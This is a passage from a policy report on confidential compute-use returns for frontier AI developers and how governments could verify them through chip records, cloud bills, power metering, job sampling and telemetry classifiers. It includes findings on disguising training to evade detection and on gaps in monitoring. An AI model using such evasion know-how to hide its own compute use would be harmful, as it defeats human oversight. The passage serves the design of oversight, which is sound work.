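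New York's rules show how **confidential filing** could work. It keeps the detail a government needs, but outside researchers can't use the figures to test official conclusions the way Denain and Wu used company finances. The filings would also be a valuable target for spies, so few officials should have access.

Publishing only industry totals hides each company's figure well when there are many companies of similar size. IFP names seven leading US developers, and some might be too small to report. Suppose five developers use 60, 35, 3, 1 and 1 units for experiments, and the government publishes the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 35 units and conclude that the largest uses at most 65, which is within about 8 per cent of the true figure. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

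Industry totals also hide a sudden change at one company. Suppose four developers have 100 units of compute each, a fifth has 20, and all five use 10 per cent for internal inference. If the smallest developer raises its share to 50 per cent, the industry-wide share rises only to 11.9 per cent. A small increase by every developer could produce the same figure. Yet Toner and colleagues worry most about a rapid acceleration inside one company.

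Publishing the median would not help, because the median of five figures is one company's exact figure, and in this example it would still be 10 per cent. A count would be more useful, such as "one of five developers more than doubled its internal inference share this year". The government should receive each company's figures. If an industry body collected them and passed on only the total, officials, like the public, would be unable to see changes at individual companies.

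### A specimen quarterly return

The return below combines the proposals with features of existing laws. No government uses it, and none of the organisations has proposed it as a whole.

| Feature | Specimen rule | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Adapted from the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill |
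| Period | Calendar quarter, with monthly figures for internal inference | Quarterly summaries in New York and California |
| Deadline | 30 days after the quarter ends | New York's guidance |
| Recipient | CAISI, in confidence | Options in Toner and colleagues |
| Units | Accelerator-hours by chip type and FLOP for each line, and dollars for the total | Chan and colleagues use FLOP |
| Public version | Industry totals and counts after one year, withheld if they would expose a company | Aggregates suggested by Chan and colleagues |
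| Corrections | Amended return, with the original figures kept | Amended incident reports in New York |

The threshold comes from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but the specimen omits the condition that limits Anthropic's framework to developers that train very large models. A company with much better methods might build a highly capable model with a smaller training run. The research-spending test is important because a revenue test alone would miss a company that does a lot of research but sells almost nothing.

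CAISI could start receiving the return through a voluntary partnership, without a new law. However, voluntary reporting would probably leave gaps, and a company would have the most reason to withdraw when its figures began to look alarming.

The next table gives an example of a completed return, using the figures from the earlier ledger as millions of accelerator-hours. To show more of the form, it splits the ledger's 12 units of pre-training into 11 of pre-training and 1 of post-training updates. In this example, the developer reports an unfinished run as pre-training, then abandons it the following quarter.

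| Line | First return | Amended return |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and mid-training of models meant for release | 20 | 11 |
| Post-training updates | 1 | 1 |
| Rollouts | 8 | 8 |
| Synthetic data generation | 10 | 10 |
| Large unreleased models, including abandoned runs | 0 | 9 |
| Small experiments designed by people | 15 | 15 |
| Small experiments designed by agents | 10 | 10 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 4 |
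| Internal inference | 7 | 7 |
| External inference | 25 | 25 |
| Idle, including reserved chips | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 112 | 112 |

A short annex would show how much of each line went to safety research and how much internal inference was used to monitor other models. It would also list the number of tokens served to staff and customers, the average price of a chip-hour, and the number and total pay of research staff. Customers' use of the company's models on other firms' chips would be listed there too, but not counted in the total.

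The developer would amend the return within 30 days of learning of any change that moved more than 5 per cent of its total compute from one line to another. Reclassifying the abandoned run would require an amendment, because the run used 9 of the 112 units, or about 8 per cent. Smaller changes could wait for a final correction one year after the quarter ended. If the developer released a model from the "large unreleased models" line after the final correction, it would report the change in its current return and leave the old quarter unchanged.

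## How could a government check the figures?

A developer's report could understate its total compute or put some compute in the wrong category. Chip records, cloud bills and electricity meters can reveal a total that is too low, but they can't show whether a run the developer reported as an experiment was really a final training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of compute are accurate and rule out undeclared ones. The researchers describe six ways of doing this, from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes, but caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or lack serious testing. A government that wanted to check compute splits soon would have to rely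 mainly on records, sampling and interviews.

### Is the total right?

A government can work out how much chip time a developer had and compare it with how much the developer reported:

available accelerator-hours = number of chips × hours in the period × share of time in service

Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips in service for 90 per cent of a 2,190-hour quarter, giving 985.5 million accelerator-hours. If the lines of its quarterly return, including idle time, add up to 900 million, then 85.5 million hours are missing. A run on 50,000 chips for 90 days would take 108 million hours, so the gap is nearly large enough to hide such a run.

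If the missing hours were on H100 chips at 34 per cent utilisation, they would be enough for about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, puts the requirement for a run of that size higher, at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million hours. But the chip's peak speed and the study's assumed utilisation imply only about 83 million hours.

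A gap of 85.5 million hours wouldn't prove the developer hid a run. If the chips were in service for 82 per cent of the quarter instead of 90, the gap would disappear. If 50,000 of them went into service halfway through the quarter, that would explain 49 million of the missing hours. The government would therefore need delivery dates, repair records and fault logs before drawing any conclusion.

A government would also need a reliable count of the developer's chips. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that governments track AI chips starting from the few companies that make them. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still had those chips. The manufacturers' sales records are essential because inspectors working only from the developer's list would miss any chip the developer left off.

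When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has an independent record of their use. Heim and colleagues note that providers already log what hardware each customer reserves and for how long, for billing, and that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to alter. A government could check Anthropic's reported total against bills from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that a customer could spread its work across several providers, so the providers would probably have to share information. Cloud bills are less useful for checking Google DeepMind, because its parent company owns the data centres.

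Electricity use can help show whether chips were busy. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a facility with idle chips still draws about 20 to 25 per cent of its full power. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and a quarter of that when idle. If the developer claimed that its chips were idle during the missing 85.5 million hours, they should have used about 26 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 103 if they were training a model.

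The difference is about 7 per cent of the electricity the whole fleet would use that quarter, so the government would have to predict the fleet's normal consumption to within a few per cent. That is difficult because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the computing it does. In Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning, for instance, the chips generating rollouts used far more energy per hour than those doing the updates.

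Financial accounts provide another check. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour, the missing hours would have cost about $214 million, and that expense must appear somewhere in the company's books. For chips the developer owns, the accounts are better evidence of how many it has than of how it used them, because a chip's purchase price is the same whether or not it is used.

Accelerator-hours are the best unit for this reconciliation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. If a government counted in FLOP, an honest report would leave a third of the chips' work unexplained.

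None of these checks would reveal a data centre that the government didn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that satellite images and intelligence work could help find one.

### Did the developer divide it correctly?

Auditors can't examine every job, but they can sample the job records, making each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used so that the sample doesn't consist mostly of small jobs.

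In the example above, auditors could number all 985.5 million accelerator-hours, draw 60 numbers at random, and look up what the chip was doing in each of those hours. If the developer had mislabelled 5 per cent of its compute, the chance that all 60 draws would miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The auditors would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one mislabelled hour. They would still have to recognise the error:

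chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − m × d)^n

Here m is the share of compute that the developer mislabelled, d is the chance that an auditor who draws a mislabelled hour notices the mistake, and n is the number of draws.

| Mislabelled share | Chance of recognising an error | Chance of finding one in 60 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 78% | 119 |
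| 1% | 100% | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 26% | 598 |

Sixty draws are enough for auditors to detect a problem, but not to measure its size precisely. If they found three errors, their best estimate would be that 5 per cent of the compute was in the wrong category, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. They would need a much larger sample to correct the developer's return.

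The developer should not know in advance which records the auditors will examine. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying the training of scientific models, makes researchers commit to their records before it selects a sample. It then picks the sample with a random number that didn't exist when the researchers committed, such as one taken from the next block of a blockchain. An AI developer could similarly commit to its job log by filing a hash of it with the government. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

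*ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, uses readings of chip activity to help choose which intervals to check. Auditors who look for suspicious jobs this way may find more errors than they would by random sampling, but they need a random sample to make an estimate for the whole quarter. They could do both and keep the results separate.

For each hour they sampled, auditors would compare the label with the job's code, settings, data and any model it saved. They could also separately interview the researcher who started the job and the manager who approved the chips, and ask each what the job was for. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about any deception and how well they lie. Interviews will become less useful if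 AI agents design more of the experiments, because there may be no person who remembers why a job ran.

### Tracing and repeating training runs

Shavit's proposal would connect chips to models automatically. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the training run that led to it.

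Shavit also calculates how many chips to inspect. If the inspection period is as long as the run, the formula is:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the developer's chips used in the run, f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy.

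If each chip saved a copy every ten days, nearly every chip in a 90-day run would save at least one. If the run used 50,000 of the developer's 500,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine only 29 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For the same chance of catching a two-day experiment on 500 chips, they would have to examine about 16,500 chips in that quarter, because the experiment involves few chips and most of them would finish without saving a copy.

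The method would therefore be good at finding large hidden runs, but impractical for checking small experiments one by one. It also depends on chip makers adding the necessary software. Shavit suggests exempting some chips used for small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much. That exemption makes sense for a rule about very large runs, but it would leave part of the experiment category unchecked.

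Auditors could also repeat part of a training run to confirm that the chips did what the records show. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. In *SciCheck*, the verifier restarts training from a saved version of the model, repeats a randomly chosen segment with the same data, and compares the result with the next saved version. If the developer reported the segment honestly, the two match except for small rounding differences.

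These differences arise because computers round after each addition, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the differences made it possible to forge the evidence in an earlier scheme called proof of learning.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, eliminated the differences by fixing the order of the calculations. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model in a way that lets anyone repeat any training step and get exactly the same result, even on a different kind of chip. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so checking 60 random steps would mean repeating about 0.07 per cent of it.

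The check takes little compute, but the training took about five times as much as ordinary optimised training, which no developer is likely to accept for a large final run. The researchers work for Gensyn, the company that owns the software they used, so a test by someone else on a larger model would be useful.

Repeating a step can't show why a developer ran it, because a step from a discarded experiment can match its records as well as one from a final run. To check the figure for final training, auditors could instead start with the released model and trace it back through each saved version, and the job that produced it, to the start of pre-training. If these jobs used much more compute than the developer reported for final training, the developer must have counted part of the run in another category.

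This wouldn't help with a large run that the developer abandoned, since there is no released model to trace back to it. Auditors would need planning documents and interviews to find out whether the developer had meant to release the resulting model.

### What can power and network measurements show?

Outside measurements can distinguish training from inference fairly well because chips behave differently during each. In each training step, the chips run the model forwards, work backwards to calculate how to improve it, and update its parameters. In a large run, the chips then exchange results, so their power use falls and rises again about once a second. Inference only runs the model forwards, and requests to a busy service don't produce such a regular rhythm.

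Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings from a chip's built-in sensors could identify training. They recorded nine measurements a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their classifier was correct 98.2 per cent of the time. But software under the operator's control normally collects these readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering.

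In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness by clamping an external probe around a GPU's power cables. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They tested only one H200 chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. An auditor would also need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence at the data centre.

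Metering a whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. The method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, continuous monitoring would produce about three false alarms a day, so it makes sense to combine many observations before accusing anyone.

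These results all come from simulated data, and the simulated training run took 90 per cent of the computing load's peak power. Training could be much harder to detect at a site that divides its chips among a final run, many experiments and millions of customers. Because the method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, it can mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training.

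The next table compares the results with and without attempts to disguise training. The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is best.

| Test | Evidence | Undisguised work | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine GPU models | 98.2% correct | 43–87% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power probe on one GPU | 97% correct | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
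| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of training detected | At least 27% of five-minute periods detected, and at least 87% of runs over a day |

Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Kimpson and colleagues found in small-scale training that the best disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A developer hiding a large run would therefore need even more chips, which would make the gap in its total harder to explain.

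The main difficulty for compute splits is that all three methods identify what a chip is doing but not what the work is for. In the earlier ledger of 100 units, 46 went to jobs that update a model. With the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report, their classifier would give about 47, which is close enough for most purposes. But nothing in the tests shows how to divide this total into 12 units for the released model, 9 for an abandoned run and 25 for small experiments. From outside, the abandoned run might have looked exactly like the successful one.

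The other 54 units, all used to run a model, have the same problem. Network traffic should help identify customer requests, because the answers leave the data centre, but it probably wouldn't distinguish an internal agent from a rollout.

Size helps to separate large training runs from small experiments. Heim and colleagues expect that cloud providers could recognise a very large training run by the number of chips, their steady use, the pattern of communication between them, and the lack of traffic to outside networks. In interviews, providers said they often collect such data already. If a provider had seen three large runs and the developer's return listed only two, a government could ask why. But Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a false alarm is reported to a regulator.

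### Who would do the auditing?

Financial auditing is the closest precedent. Auditors can examine contracts, invoices and chip purchases, so they are well placed to check a developer's total. They also have reason to check how a company divides its compute costs between serving customers and R&D, but little reason to separate experiments from final training runs within R&D.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a new profession that would check AI developers' safety and security claims. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. The scheme covers much more than compute, but at each level they consider whether auditors could detect undisclosed training runs.

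| Level | Relevant access | Undisclosed training runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, selected documents and company statements | Not detectable | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Not detectable | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Detailed compute accounts and continuous monitoring, for several years | Most major runs detectable | Several million dollars a year |
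| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even fairly small runs detectable | Several million dollars a year |

A level 2 auditor could check the labels on a sample of jobs, which would be a large improvement on an unaudited return. But the auditor would have to assume the company wasn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become practical in early to mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested enough soon.

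An audit would cost the largest developers little. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, even a permanent audit might cost no more per year than an hour or two of compute. Finding enough qualified auditors and keeping them independent are likely to be bigger problems. From level 3 up, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay.

The audit laws leave open what auditors could learn about compute. The safety audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 might cover how a developer divides its compute, but only if the developer's safety commitments depended on that division. Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, addressed who would do the checking. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could keep out unqualified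 firms, but auditors would still need a right to see the job records.

Evaluators who work inside a company might learn more about the purpose of a training run than visiting auditors would. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded outside evaluators. If these evaluators could attend planning meetings and read the job logs, they would know when a developer had planned to release the model from a run it later abandoned. They would add little to a check of the compute split if they could only test finished models.

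Developers will worry about showing outsiders their code and plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods companies already use when negotiating mergers, such as letting a small team read sensitive documents in a secure room. Different auditors could also examine different parts of the company. For a compute return, the government would need only the auditors' conclusions and error rates, so the underlying records could stay with the company.

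### When rules depend on the figures

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how far they have automated research because they fear government intervention. The temptation would be greatest if a rule applied above a fixed threshold. Suppose developers faced stricter duties once internal inference exceeded 10 per cent of their compute. A developer at 12 per cent could get down to 9 per cent by reclassifying doubtful cases as evaluation. It might have a reasonable argument for each decision, so auditors looking for false labels could find nothing wrong.

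A government could reduce this temptation by basing the rule on a broader total, such as the sum of internal inference, evaluation and experiments designed by agents. Moving compute from one of these categories to another would then not change the total. The total would be less precise, because a developer could exceed the limit just by testing its models more thoroughly. It would therefore be better if a high figure triggered a closer inspection rather than an automatic penalty. Auditors could also count doubtful cases separately from clear errors and check whether the doubtful ones all favoured the developer.

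It would also help to require developers to use the same records for several purposes. A company has a reason to report a lot of R&D compute when it claims tax relief for research, but may prefer to report less to a regulator if it fears regulation. If both reports had to use the same records, understating R&D compute to the regulator would reduce the company's tax relief. This would work better for checking total R&D compute than for checking how it was split, since tax officials don't usually care whether a run was an experiment or a final one.

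Fines as small as New York's would do little to deter a large developer, but executives might take more care if they had to sign the return personally, as US executives do with financial accounts.

Developers could also refuse to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors can. They propose rewarding whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for compute. Hiding a large run would usually involve engineers, managers and finance staff, and any of them could claim the reward.
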